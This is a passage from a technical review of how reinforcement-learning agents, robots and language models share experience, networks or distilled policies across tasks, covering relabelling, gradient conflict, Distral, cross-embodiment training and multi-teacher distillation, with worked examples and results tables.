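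Much of the problem with shared weights came from how the training method weighted the roles. It averaged the loss over the tokens in each output, so each token in an aggregator's 100-token decision counted 20 times as much as a token in a voter's 2,000-token solution. The aggregator therefore dominated the updates, and the voters learned slowly. When Zeng and colleagues weighted the roles by output length in the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team, the team learned almost as fast with shared weights as with separate ones and reached about the same peak.

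Accuracy then declined with further training, as it had when the voters and the aggregator used separate weights. In that setup, the three voters shared one set of weights, which received three updates for every one the aggregator's weights received. Combining the three updates into one delayed the decline without slowing learning, and the team eventually outperformed the model trained alone.

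## Reusing logged experience from other tasks and other robots

An agent can also learn from attempts at a different task. If a robot that is supposed to lift a carrot lifts a banana instead, it fails at its own task, but the recording shows how to lift a banana. Changing the recorded reward from 0 to 1, which is called relabelling, lets a robot that is learning to lift bananas train on the attempt as if it were its own.

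As with any exchange of episodes, the tasks must have the same transitions, and the learner must be able to calculate its own reward from the recording. The record of how the arm moved and where the banana went is then valid for every task, and only the reward changes.

### What agents with different rewards can gain

*Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (Tuynman and Ortner, 2022) calculates how much a group of agents can gain when they have the same transitions but different rewards. It measures regret, the reward an agent misses by not following its best policy from the start. If the best policy earns 0.8 per step and an agent has earned 700 after 1,000 steps, its regret is 100.

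In their algorithm, each agent works out which MDPs are plausible given the data so far, and acts as if the most favourable one were true. The agents pool their observations to estimate the transitions, but each estimates its rewards from its own steps. With probability 1 − δ, the total regret of N agents after T steps each is at most

15 · (D · √S + √N) · √(S · A · N · T · log(8 · A · N · T / δ))

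S is the number of states and A the number of actions. D is the diameter of the MDP: the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, by the quickest policy. As long as N is below D · √S, the average regret per agent is on the order of

D · S · √(A · T / N)

The same bound applies to a lone agent using the same kind of algorithm, with N = 1, so pooling divides the guaranteed regret by √N. With 100 states and a diameter of 20, a group of 16 agents would cut the bound to a quarter, and the √N reduction holds for up to 200 agents. In larger groups, most of the remaining regret comes from each agent having to learn its own rewards, which the others cannot help with. The limit on N disappears if all the agents have the same rewards. Relabelling should have a similar effect, since an agent that can calculate its rewards doesn't have to learn them.

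The saving applies to the group's total. Tuynman and Ortner point out that one agent's data may be of little use to another, so the theorem does not establish a saving for any particular pair of agents.

### Robots that pool their attempts

Sharing experience is valuable for robots because every attempt takes real time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (2016), two robots that trained together learned to pull open a door in about 2.5 hours. The final policy succeeded in all 20 tests.

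In *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search* (Yahya, Li and colleagues, 2016), four robot arms each practised opening a separate door. The handles differed, and the experimenters varied the doors' positions. Each arm refined a simple controller for its door, starting from a human demonstration. Meanwhile, one neural network learned to imitate all the controllers using camera images. Some of the recorded attempts came from outdated policies, so the training method reweighted them with importance ratios.

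All four arms could then use the network to open a door with an unfamiliar handle in most of the positions tested. One arm still succeeded about half the time after the experimenters moved its camera by 4 or 5 centimetres. A policy trained with one arm and one door failed with the new door and with the new camera positions. But its training involved fewer doors as well as fewer arms, so the benefit may come from practising on varied doors. In simulation, where the number of arms was the main difference, groups of up to eight learned faster but needed somewhat more attempts in total.

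*MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) applied relabelling on a much larger scale. Seven arms made nearly 800,000 attempts over 16 months. The experimenters tested them on 12 tasks: lifting any object, lifting seven particular objects, and four ways of placing an object on a plate. A separate network used the final camera images of each attempt to classify which tasks it had accomplished. The network's error rate was low on most tasks, but it missed 10% of successful placements in the plate's top-left section.

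The data were very uneven, with 635,000 attempts at lifting any object but only 4,000 to 6,000 at each of seven rarer tasks. Kalashnikov and colleagues compared not reusing attempts across tasks, reusing them only within the same skill (lifting or placing), and reusing them for every task. They also tried balancing each training batch so that every task had an equal share and the proportion of successes stayed constant. In every case, a single network learned all 12 tasks. The table shows average success rates in percent, based on 100 attempts per task.

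| Attempts reused | All 12 tasks, unbalanced | Seven rare tasks, unbalanced | All 12 tasks, balanced | Seven rare tasks, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32 | 19 | 55 | 47 |
| Within the same skill | 46 | 31 | 58 | 51 |
| For every task | 21 | 14 | 35 | 21 |

Separate networks trained only on their own task's data succeeded in 88% of attempts at lifting any object, but in at most 2% of attempts at each of the four rare lifting tasks. The full system, with balancing and reuse within a skill, raised the success rates on those four tasks to between 29% and 51%.

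Balancing the batches accounts for more of this gain than relabelling does. With balanced batches, reuse within a skill added only 3 points on average, which could be chance. Kalashnikov and colleagues report a larger average gain on rare tasks, from 42% to 50%, but they leave out one of the seven, placing an object in the top-left section, where reuse lowered the success rate from 75% to 53%.

Reusing every attempt for every task did worse than reusing none. In the balanced runs, success at placing an object in the plate's bottom section fell from 57% to 2%. A lifting attempt is correctly labelled as a failure at placing, but it teaches the robot very little about placing. Hundreds of thousands of these failures crowded out the near misses it could have learned from.

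Failures from related tasks can be very useful. A policy trained on 12,000 successful sausage lifts and 4,600 failures succeeded only 3% of the time. The full system trained on the same successes but many more relabelled failures, including attempts that lifted the wrong object, and succeeded 39% of the time. It also learned 11 other tasks, so the extra failures may not explain the whole difference.

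Old data also helped with new tasks. After 11,000 attempts at picking up a cloth and 3,000 at covering an object with it, the system succeeded 70% and 44% of the time, respectively, compared with 33% and 5% for a policy trained on the two new tasks alone.

More recent systems let robots share experience while they work. In *SOP* (2026), using four robots instead of one raised the success rate after three hours of training from 80.5% to 92.5%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses a fleet of 96 robots. Robots assigned to the same task share a policy, which improves from recorded attempts and their outcomes without further human demonstrations.

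### How correct data can make a policy worse

Relabelling is riskier in offline learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot make new attempts. If it overestimates an action that the data rarely contain, it never gets to try the action and find out. Offline methods therefore keep the learned policy close to the data. They choose the policy that maximises

expected reward − α · distance from the data policy

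The data policy is the share of each action among the recorded steps in each state, and α sets how strongly the agent must stick to it. In *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) explain why this constraint can make correctly relabelled data harmful. Relabelling corrects the rewards, but adding the relabelled steps also changes the data policy the agent must stick to.

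Suppose a simulated walker is learning to jump. In some state, pushing off is worth 2 and taking a stride is worth 1. Of the 100 recorded steps from this state, 90 are push-offs, so the odds of pushing off in the data are 9 to 1. If α = 1 and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two policies are, the best policy multiplies these odds by e^(2 − 1), or about 2.7, and so pushes off 96% of the time.

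Adding 2,800 relabelled steps from walkers that were learning to run, all of them strides, lowers the ratio of push-offs to strides in the data to 90 to 2,810. The best policy then pushes off only 8% of the time. The values of both actions are still correct, but the policy has moved towards the runners' behaviour.

Yu and colleagues found this effect in a simulated two-legged walker with three tasks. The jumping data contained 5,000 expert steps, while the data for running forwards and backwards contained about 141,000 lower-quality steps. The jumping policy scored 1,575 when trained on its own data and 885 when trained on all the data. The divergence between the policy learned from jumping data alone and the data policy rose from 3.1 to 27.5.

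A larger divergence is not always harmful. When the data for all three tasks came from mediocre policies, full sharing raised the average score from 285 to 748, even though the divergence more than doubled. More data reduce the error from having few samples, and a mediocre jumper loses less by staying close to other walkers' behaviour. In a third test, where each task had about 110,000 steps of mixed quality, full sharing lowered the average from 1,300 to 1,113.

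### Choosing which steps to borrow

In conservative data sharing, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, a learner borrows a step only if it looks at least as good as the better steps in its own data. For task i, it adds a step with state s and action a if

Q̂(s, a, i) ≥ the k-th percentile of Q̂ over task i's own data

Q̂ is a cautious estimate of the Q-value, which the learner lowers for actions that are rare in the data. If k is 90, a borrowed step must have a higher estimate than 90% of the learner's own steps. The learner repeats the selection during training because its estimates change.

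The table compares average scores for the walker and success rates for the other tasks. Two of the four door and drawer tasks had very small expert datasets. In the maze, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach one of seven goals using data not directed at any particular goal.

| Task | No sharing | Full sharing | Selective sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running forwards | 590 | 701 | 1,058 |
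| Walker, running backwards | 615 | 757 | 565 |
| Walker, jumping | 1,575 | 885 | 1,418 |
| Doors and drawers, 4 tasks | 33.4% | 59.4% | 70.1% |
| Large maze, 7 goals | 13.3% | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| Lifting and placing from images, 10 tasks | 60.8% | 66.4% | 74.8% |

Selective sharing prevented most of the damage to jumping and gave the best average in every group of tasks. For the walker, however, the entire gain over no sharing came from running forwards. Scores on the other two tasks were lower than without sharing, though the differences could be due to chance.

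Yu and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, which accepts a step only if it brings the data policy closer to the learned policy. This rule was too strict in three of the four maze tests, where its success rate was 0%. It outscored the main method at jumping, 1,502 to 1,418, even though its divergence was higher (13.3 versus 2.9). Divergence alone therefore does not predict which data will help.

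The image-based tasks resemble MT-Opt's, but here full sharing did better than both no sharing and sharing within hand-picked skills (62.3%). Task similarity is therefore not enough to decide what to share, because the result also depends on the data collected for each task. Conservative data sharing doesn't need hand-picked groups, but it still requires a known reward formula and identical transitions across tasks.

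### Sharing only where two tasks agree

Two tasks can require the same behaviour in one place and opposite behaviour in another. If two robots must leave a room through the same gate and then reach goals on opposite sides, they can share what they learn on the way to the gate but not beyond it. *Sharing Experience in Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (Vuong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that learns where tasks can share experience.

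Each task has its own policy and its own estimate of each action's advantage over the expected result. An action counts as evidence that two tasks should share data from a state if its advantage has the same sign for both, and as evidence against sharing if the signs differ, as when moving left has an advantage of +0.4 for one task and −0.4 for the other. A separate network learns from these comparisons to predict the probability that two tasks should share data in a given state.

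The policies then train on each other's steps from the shared states, using importance ratios and limiting the size of each update. The receiver uses the advantage that the sender estimated for the sender's task, without relabeling the steps, so the two tasks must agree in those states.

In grid worlds with several goals, the sharing policies learned faster and more steadily than policies trained independently. They did almost as well as policies for which the experimenters had specified where to share. Training one policy on all the tasks worked well with two goals, but in a house with five rooms and four goals, that policy got stuck on poor solutions to some tasks. Sharing helped less when each policy collected more attempts of its own between updates.

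The method can compare two tasks only where both have tried the same action in the same state. Such overlap is common in a small grid but rare for a robot with continuous joint angles. Vuong and colleagues suggest grouping similar states to extend the method to such cases.

### Robots with different bodies

Relabelling is not enough when robots have different bodies, because the same command has different effects and one robot may have joints that another lacks. Researchers therefore give the network a description of each joint, such as its position and strength. The network combines the information from however many joints the robot has, then produces a command for each.

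Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, trained such a network on a million recorded steps of walking from each of 16 simulated robots: nine with four legs, six with two and one with six. When the recordings came from expert policies, the shared network averaged a score of 63.4 and separate networks averaged 63.3, so pooling made almost no difference to the average.

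When 70% of the steps came from the early, clumsy part of each robot's training, the average fell only from 39.4 to 37.6, but the results for individual robots changed far more.

| Robot | Legs | Trained alone | Trained with the other 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | 4 | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Badger | 4 | 16.0 | 40.5 |
| ANYmal B | 4 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| Nao | 2 | 91.6 | 86.4 |
| Unitree H1 | 2 | 54.5 | 6.0 |
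| Unitree G1 | 2 | 78.9 | 0.9 |

Four of the quadrupeds gained more than 10 points, while the H1 and G1 learned almost nothing. Abe and colleagues blame conflicting gradients, where one robot's update undoes another's. They suggest that the H1 and G1 did worst because the dataset contained few similar bodies. The lack of similar bodies cannot be the whole explanation, since Nao and another small two-legged robot lost only about 5 points each.

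The statistical evidence for conflicting gradients is also weaker than it looks. Abe and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between how much a robot gained from pooling and how well its gradients agreed with the others', but they included only the six robots with the largest changes. The correlation across all 16, calculated from the same figures, is about 0.28.

Their remedy is to group robots with similar bodies. They represent each robot as a graph of its torso, joints and feet, group the robots by the distances between these graphs, and update the shared policy with one group's data at a time. The value networks still learn from all the robots together. On the clumsy forward-walking data, this raised the average score from 37.6 without grouping to 52.0, compared with 39.4 for training each robot separately. Random groups reached only 38.7, and groups based mainly on the number of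 legs reached 34.5.

Updating each group separately also increases the number of updates. When Abe and colleagues gave the ungrouped method the same number of updates and the same amount of data, it reached 44.2. Nearly half the gain therefore came from the extra updates, and the rest from the grouping.

Training on other robots' data first may also help a robot that then trains only on its own. In another test, Abe and colleagues trained a network on data from 15 robots, then continued with only the remaining robot's data. The G1 learned faster this way than from scratch, although its performance had collapsed when it trained alongside the others.

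Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, trained one policy on 50 simulated legged robots through trial and error instead of recordings. They also varied the robots' sizes, masses and motors, which produced up to 10 million different bodies. Training took 100 million steps per robot, about 40 hours on one graphics processor. They did not compare the policy with separately trained ones, so their results do not show whether each robot gained from the others.

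They did test the policy on robots it had never trained on. It controlled two real four-legged robots very well, even when people pushed them or pulled their legs. One of these had a spine joint that no training robot had. Two-legged robots were harder. The Booster T1 walked forwards and sideways but often fell when turning or walking backwards. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), training on more bodies improved control of unfamiliar ones, while adding more data from a few bodies soon stopped helping. However, the shared policy in that study learned purely by imitating experts trained separately for each body.

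When Bohlinger and Peters trained a policy on only the other 49 robots, it left the H1 too unstable for them to try it on the real robot. After they included the H1 in training, the real H1 walked well in every direction.

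## One shared network or one distilled policy for related tasks

Relabelling lets agents with different tasks share recordings, and they can also share the network that learns from those recordings. If a robot arm must open drawers, press buttons and stack blocks, one network trained on all three tasks has more data to learn from than a network trained on one. It also has to learn only once how to find an object and reach for it. But every task changes the same weights, so an update that improves performance on one task can worsen it on another.

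### When two tasks pull on the same weights

Suppose a network has two weights and trains on two tasks. Task 1 has the gradient (4, 0), so its reward rises steeply with the first weight and doesn't depend on the second. Task 2 has the gradient (−1, 1), so its reward rises if the first weight goes down and the second goes up. The mean of the two gradients is (1.5, 0.5).

To estimate how a small update changes a task's reward, we multiply the update by the task's gradient, weight by weight, and add the results. The mean update gives 4 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 6 for task 1 and −1 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = −1 for task 2, so it harms task 2.

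Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced a repair called PCGrad. Two gradients g₁ and g₂ conflict if their product, calculated in the same way, is negative. Here it is −4. PCGrad then removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) · g₂ = (4, 0) + 2 · (−1, 1) = (2, 2)

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₁|²) · g₁ = (−1, 1) + 0.25 · (4, 0) = (0, 1)

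| Update | Change in weights | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the original gradients | (1.5, 0.5) | +6 | −1 | +2.5 |
| Mean after PCGrad | (1, 1.5) | +4 | +0.5 | +2.25 |

PCGrad's update helps both tasks, but averaging the gradients raises the average reward more. So if only the average matters, conflict alone is no reason to change the update. Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients do harm when one is also much larger than the other and the reward curves so sharply that a gradient is accurate only for very small steps.

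Curvature can reverse the ranking in the table. Suppose the average reward also falls by x²/2 when the first weight moves by x. A full step along the plain mean moves that weight by 1.5 and gains 2.5 − 1.125 = 1.375. PCGrad moves it by 1 and gains 2.25 − 0.5 = 1.75. The plain update does worse because task 1 gains less from such a large move than its gradient implies.

Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as closing a door or pressing a button on a coffee machine. With PCGrad, a single network learned all ten tasks in a smaller set and about 70% of the full 50. Without it, a shared network learned less than half of each set. Agents trained separately on each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, and so better than the shared network without it, but they needed about 2 million more steps than PCGrad on the ten tasks and 15 million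 more on the 50.

If two tasks' gradients are (3, 0) and (−1, 0), PCGrad cancels both, even though raising the first weight would still increase the average reward. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence guarantee covers only two tasks.

### Tasks with larger rewards

A task can produce larger gradients simply because its rewards are larger. If the reward for success is 100 in one task and 1 in another, a network that learns values by reducing squared errors starts with errors and gradients about 100 times as large on the first task. The network then improves mainly at that task.

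Researchers often clip rewards to a common maximum, but *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) points out that some tasks can still dominate training, partly because they give rewards more often. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to about 100 times as much as a reward of 1 every hundred steps. The paper's method therefore normalises the returns, which puts the tasks on a similar scale.

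Scaling the gradients to equal length would also have fixed the example with two weights. At length 1, the gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71), and their mean of about (0.15, 0.35) helps both tasks. This works for any two gradients that don't point in exactly opposite directions. With three or more tasks, however, the gradients of several tasks can together outweigh that of another, so the mean can still harm that task. That may be why Yu and colleagues got much worse results when they changed only the gradients' lengths than when they also changed the directions.

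### Separate policies around a common one

Tasks can also share behaviour without sharing all their weights. In *Distral*, a method that Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017) developed at DeepMind, each task i has its own policy πᵢ, and a distilled policy π₀ captures what the task policies have in common. The method maximises this sum over all tasks:

Σ E[ Σ γᵗ · (Rᵢ − c_KL · log(πᵢ / π₀) − c_Ent · log πᵢ) ]

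The inner sum runs over the time steps t, and πᵢ and π₀ are the probabilities that the two policies give to the action taken. Rᵢ is the task's ordinary reward. The next term penalizes actions to which the distilled policy gives a low probability, and c_KL sets the strength of the penalty. The last term, whose strength is c_Ent, rewards a policy for staying random, because the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number.

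Only the middle term involves the distilled policy, and the best π₀ is an average of the task policies. If two tasks visit a state equally often and go right there with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the distilled policy goes right with probability 0.7. This is distillation, but the result also feeds back into the task policies, which take the form

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s)^α · exp(β · Qᵢ(s, a))

where α = c_KL / (c_KL + c_Ent) and β = 1 / (c_KL + c_Ent).

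Suppose both strengths are 0.5, so α = 0.5 and β = 1. In some state, the distilled policy goes right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. An agent that has learned nothing about that state in its own task has equal Q-values for both actions, so its odds of going right are the square root of 9 to 1, or 3 to 1, and it goes right 75% of the time. If it then learns that left is worth 2 more, the odds shift toward left by a factor of e², and it goes left 71% of the time. Jin and colleagues' PAvg replaced every agent's policy with the average, whereas here the average is only a starting point that an agent's own Q-values can outweigh.

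Without the bonus for randomness, learning an easy task could interfere with learning the others. The agent finds reward on the easy task first, its policy for that task becomes nearly deterministic, and the distilled policy follows. The policies for the harder tasks then copy that behaviour before the agent has found any reward on those tasks.

Teh and colleagues first tried Distral on a grid with two rooms joined by a corridor. Each task had a goal in a different place, and the agent started at a random position. The agent lost 0.1 per step and 0.5 for hitting a wall, and earned 1 at the goal. Distral learned considerably faster than separate policies. In the corridor, its distilled policy kept the agent moving in whichever direction it was already going, which gets it to the other room quickly whatever the task.

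This worked because the state included the agent's previous action. If the state had included only the position, the distilled policy would have averaged tasks that cross to the left with tasks that cross to the right, and might have done little better than choosing a direction at random. The push and pull doors caused the same problem.

The larger tests used DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments. Teh and colleagues compared several versions of Distral with independent A3C learners and with one A3C network trained on all the tasks. Every method had the same number of steps per task.

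| Tasks | How much they differ | Distral against independent learners | Distral against one shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mazes | little | faster, higher final score | faster, higher final score |
| 4 navigation and memory tasks | moderately | higher final score | higher final score |
| 8 games of laser tag | a lot | no significant difference | clearly better |

In the mazes, the single shared network learned well in some runs, but in others it failed to learn or got worse after a good start. Distral was much more reliable over 36 runs with different settings. In laser tag, independent learners beat the shared network, which is negative transfer. Distral avoided that loss but gained little from the other tasks. Its versions without the bonus for randomness learned faster in the mazes but reached lower final scores, as expected from the argument about easy tasks.

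### Why more tasks can make a network better

Conflicts explain how sharing can hurt, but a shared network can also learn better features than any one task could teach it. D'Eramo, Tateo and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Knowledge in Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a network with separate input layers for each task, shared layers in the middle and separate output layers. With T tasks and n samples from each, their bound on the average error of one round of value updates has roughly this form:

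C₁ / √n + C₂ / √(n · T) + smallest achievable error

C₁ measures how hard the separate layers are to learn, and C₂ measures the same for the shared layers. Only the second term shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Suppose that with one task the separate layers contribute 0.2 to the error and the shared layers contribute 0.8. The total falls from 1.0 to 0.6 with four tasks and to 0.4 with 16, but never below 0.2. Sharing therefore helps most when the part the tasks have in common is the harder part to learn, such as interpreting camera images.

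If the tasks have little in common, no shared layers of a given size suit them all, and the last term, the smallest achievable error, goes up. D'Eramo and colleagues note that more tasks may need more features, which makes learning harder again. The bound also covers only the average over tasks, so sharing can still worsen performance on one of them.

Their experiments mostly showed gains from sharing. In four versions of a task where a car must climb a hill, with different car masses and engine strengths, a shared network came much closer to the correct Q-values than separate networks. They then trained a deep Q-network on five classic control problems, taking one step in each problem at a time. It did better than independent learners on three, including Cart Pole. It was slightly slower than they were on the car problem, and sharing made no difference on a pendulum task that was already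 easy.

D'Eramo and colleagues also moved the shared layers to a task they had not been trained on. Freezing these layers gave the new learner a head start, but the learner soon stopped improving. Freezing them for only the first ten rounds of training worked best. The new output layers start out random, so without the freeze their early errors would probably have damaged features that were already useful.

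### Thirty similar tasks and 57 different games

DeepMind's IMPALA system shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Many copies of the agent play at once and send their recorded steps to a central learner, which corrects for their slightly outdated policies using importance ratios capped at 1. *IMPALA* (2018) reports results for one network trained on 30 DeepMind Lab tasks and another trained on 57 Atari games. Neither network received a label for the task it was playing.

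| Training | 30 DeepMind Lab tasks, mean score | 57 Atari games, mean score |
|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 44.5% | 957.6% |
| One network for all tasks | 46.5% | 176.9% |
| One network, with settings tuned during training | 49.4% | see row above |

Scores are percentages of human performance, with each DeepMind Lab task capped at 100%. The network that scored 176.9% on Atari also had its settings tuned during training, so the tuning did not prevent the loss in performance.

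On the DeepMind Lab tasks, the fair comparison is between 46.5% for the shared network and 44.5% for the separate networks, which had no such tuning. Sharing gave a small gain on average and helped most clearly on language tasks and laser tag. A shared network can therefore help on laser tag, despite the losses in the Distral tests.

The shared Atari network trained on 200 million frames of each game, as many as the separate networks did, but still did far worse. A few games with huge scores inflate both means, but the shared network's median was only 59.7%. Atari games have different pictures, rules and controls, so a feature that is useful in one may be useless in another, whereas the DeepMind Lab tasks all share the same 3D world.

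### Do larger networks remove the conflict?

Some of the harm may come from networks that are too small. Network designs made for training on many tasks, which route tasks through different modules or combine shared building blocks, also tend to have more parameters. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) compares such designs with an ordinary network widened to the same size, and the ordinary network matched or beat them on Meta-World. The paper also cites earlier work which found that gradient repairs such as PCGrad add little to a well-regularised network.

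The extra size mattered mainly in the critic, the network that estimates values. A small actor, the network that chooses actions, performed about as well as a large one if the critic stayed large, but shrinking the critic hurt performance badly. The critic has more to learn because it must fit a different value function for every task.

In large networks trained on only ten tasks, many units went dormant, which is a sign that a network is losing its ability to learn anything new. Almost none went dormant when the networks were trained on 50 tasks. McLean and colleagues compared shared networks only with one another, not with independent learners, so their results don't show whether each task gained from the others. Meta-World is also an easy test, with one robot, similar tasks and frequent rewards.

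Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, did make the comparison with independent learners, on more than 280 tasks from five benchmarks. They made three changes to a standard method:

- They used a much larger critic, with normalisation to keep its training stable.
- The critic predicts how likely each range of returns is, instead of a single number. The training signal then depends on differences between probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so a task with large rewards no longer dominates. Each task's rewards are also divided by the largest return seen so far.
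- Each task has a learned embedding in the network's input, as Jin and colleagues' agents had, instead of its own output layer.

The larger critic accounted for about 60% of the improvement. Conflicts between gradients also became rarer as the network grew, even in networks trained on only one task, so the usual measure of conflict probably picks up some noise as well as real conflict between tasks.

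One network trained this way matched or outperformed independent learners using the same method. On 20 tasks for a simulated humanoid with hands, it needed half as many steps per task and a fortieth as many updates as the best earlier single-task method. In another test, Nauman and colleagues trained networks on three, six or nine humanoid tasks and compared their scores on the three tasks they had in common. Training on more tasks improved the scores, especially for the largest networks.

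They also found that an agent learned a new task faster when it started with the shared network's weights than when it started with the network's recorded steps.

Some negative transfer remained. Nauman and colleagues acknowledge that their network learns slightly more slowly when learning one task does not help with the others. Older methods often failed to learn at all in such cases, so using a larger network seems to have reduced the harm to a small delay.

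### Sharing a model of the physics

Tasks conflict less when they share a network that predicts what happens next than when they share one that chooses actions. One task may require a robot to turn left where another requires it to turn right, but turning left has the same result in both. For this reason, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a shared world model in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*. The model predicts the next state and reward, and they used it to plan before each action.

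The argument for sharing is that agents with related tasks need to learn the physics only once. Suppose learning the physics takes 900,000 steps and learning one task's rewards takes 100,000. Nine agents that each learn both need 9 million steps in total. If they share what they learn about the physics, they need 900,000 + 9 × 100,000 = 1.8 million.

The proof assumes that networks without a world model share nothing useful, but Nauman and colleagues measured gains that contradict this. The proof also assumes that the physics is the same in every task. In the experiments, though, the world model did worse without a label for the task, probably because some tasks include stairs, poles or hurdles that others lack.

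The method scored higher than Nauman and colleagues' standard version on most humanoid tasks after a million steps, though it had only 16 million parameters and theirs had about 256 million. Its average score on eight tasks rose as the number of training tasks increased from one to four to nine. It did worse than the larger network at a difficult sitting task, perhaps because contact between parts of the robot's own body is hard to predict. Keeping a separate buffer of recorded steps for each task mattered more than any other part of the design that Liu and colleagues tested, and MT-Opt's robots had also needed batches balanced across tasks.

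Splitting the world model into several expert modules can also help. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) does this and reaches a 74.5% success rate on Meta-World's 50 tasks from camera images alone. Adding modules improved the results more than enlarging other parts of the network.

### Language models trained on several subjects

Language model developers face the same choice when they want one model to be good at mathematics, programming and conversation. They can mix all the subjects in each batch of GRPO training, train on one subject after another, or train separate models and combine them.

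*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) describes two problems with training a model on one subject after another. The model may forget the earlier subject, or it may become rigid and learn less from the later one. Mathematics training usually made the model's choices less random, while chat training made them more random. A model trained on mathematics first therefore explored less during chat training, while training on chat first let it explore more in mathematics.

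The kind of reward also matters. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the prompts and the rewards separately. A program can score answers to mathematics problems, but open-ended prompts need a reward model, a network that scores answer quality. The table combines these findings with those of *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which trained models on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and acting as agents.

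| Training | Effect on other subjects |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, then chat | Chat improves less than with chat training alone |
| Chat, then mathematics | Mathematics benefits from more exploration |
| Chat prompts with a reward model | Mathematics and programming improve nearly as much as from mathematics training |
| Any prompts with an answer checker | Open-ended answers soon stop improving |
| Several subjects that need reasoning | The subjects help one another |

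*To Mix or To Merge* found little interference between subjects overall, so a model can learn several at once. The damage from training in sequence therefore does not mean that the subjects are incompatible.

Predicting which updates will do harm is harder. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) tested whether gradient conflict predicts how much a chat update damages a model's mathematical ability. In 32 runs from the same starting point, the correlations were −0.19 for the whole network and −0.22 when measured part by part, whereas a useful warning sign would have had a clearly positive correlation. A measure of how far successive updates undid one another had a correlation of 0.40, but with so few runs the true figure could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.69. The link between conflict and harm was also weak across Abe and colleagues' 16 robots. PCGrad's worked example is sound, but a conflict at one moment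 is weak evidence about the state of a large network many updates later.

### Specialists that teach one student

Many developers now train specialists separately and then distil them into one model. The usual method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation:

1. The developers make several copies of one model and train each copy on its own subject, usually with reinforcement learning.
2. A student model writes answers to prompts from all the subjects.
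3. For each prompt, the specialist in that subject calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens.
4. The student shifts its probabilities towards the specialist's.

The number of specialists varies widely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and agent tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses five, *Motif 3* (2026) seven and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) twelve. DeepSeek and Nvidia also use the method, according to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026).

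The student usually minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence from the specialist's policy q at each token:

Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / q(a))

Here π is the student's policy and the sum runs over all possible tokens a. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51, and it falls to zero when the student matches the specialist.

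Motif 3's developers used a version that takes less computation because it scores only the token the student wrote. The feedback is log(0.9/0.5) = +0.59 for the first token and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for the second. They turned off all other rewards at this stage. A specialist's feedback on every token gives the student far more information than a single reward at the end of a long answer.

The student could instead imitate the specialists' answers, but *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* explains that these don't show it how to recover from its own mistakes, because a specialist rarely makes the same ones. Learning from its own answers also avoids most of the trouble that language models have learning from another model's attempts, since the student's current policy produces the data and only the judgement comes from elsewhere.

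### Reasons to train specialists separately

*MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives two reasons for the approach. Training on all subjects together has to reconcile updates that may compete, and training on them in sequence makes the result depend on the order. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* says that averaging the specialists' weights, or fine-tuning on one subject after another, improves one subject while making another worse.

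Convenience is another reason to train specialists separately, and perhaps the stronger one, because *To Mix or To Merge* found little interference. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, separate teams can train and test their specialists independently, each with its own rewards and settings. However, this approach requires extra machinery. Solar Open 2's twelve specialists, with 250 billion parameters each, don't all fit on the graphics processors at once, so the developers keep one there and swap in the others as needed.

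Distillation does not remove the competition between subjects, because the student is still one network. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that, at three model sizes, students taught by several specialists did no better than a student of the single best specialist, and picked up little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. The feedback on following instructions varied several times as much as the feedback on mathematics, so it dominated the updates. This is the same problem as unequal reward scales, and it had a similar fix. Dividing each subject's feedback by its typical spread improved the results, mostly by reducing the feedback on following instructions.

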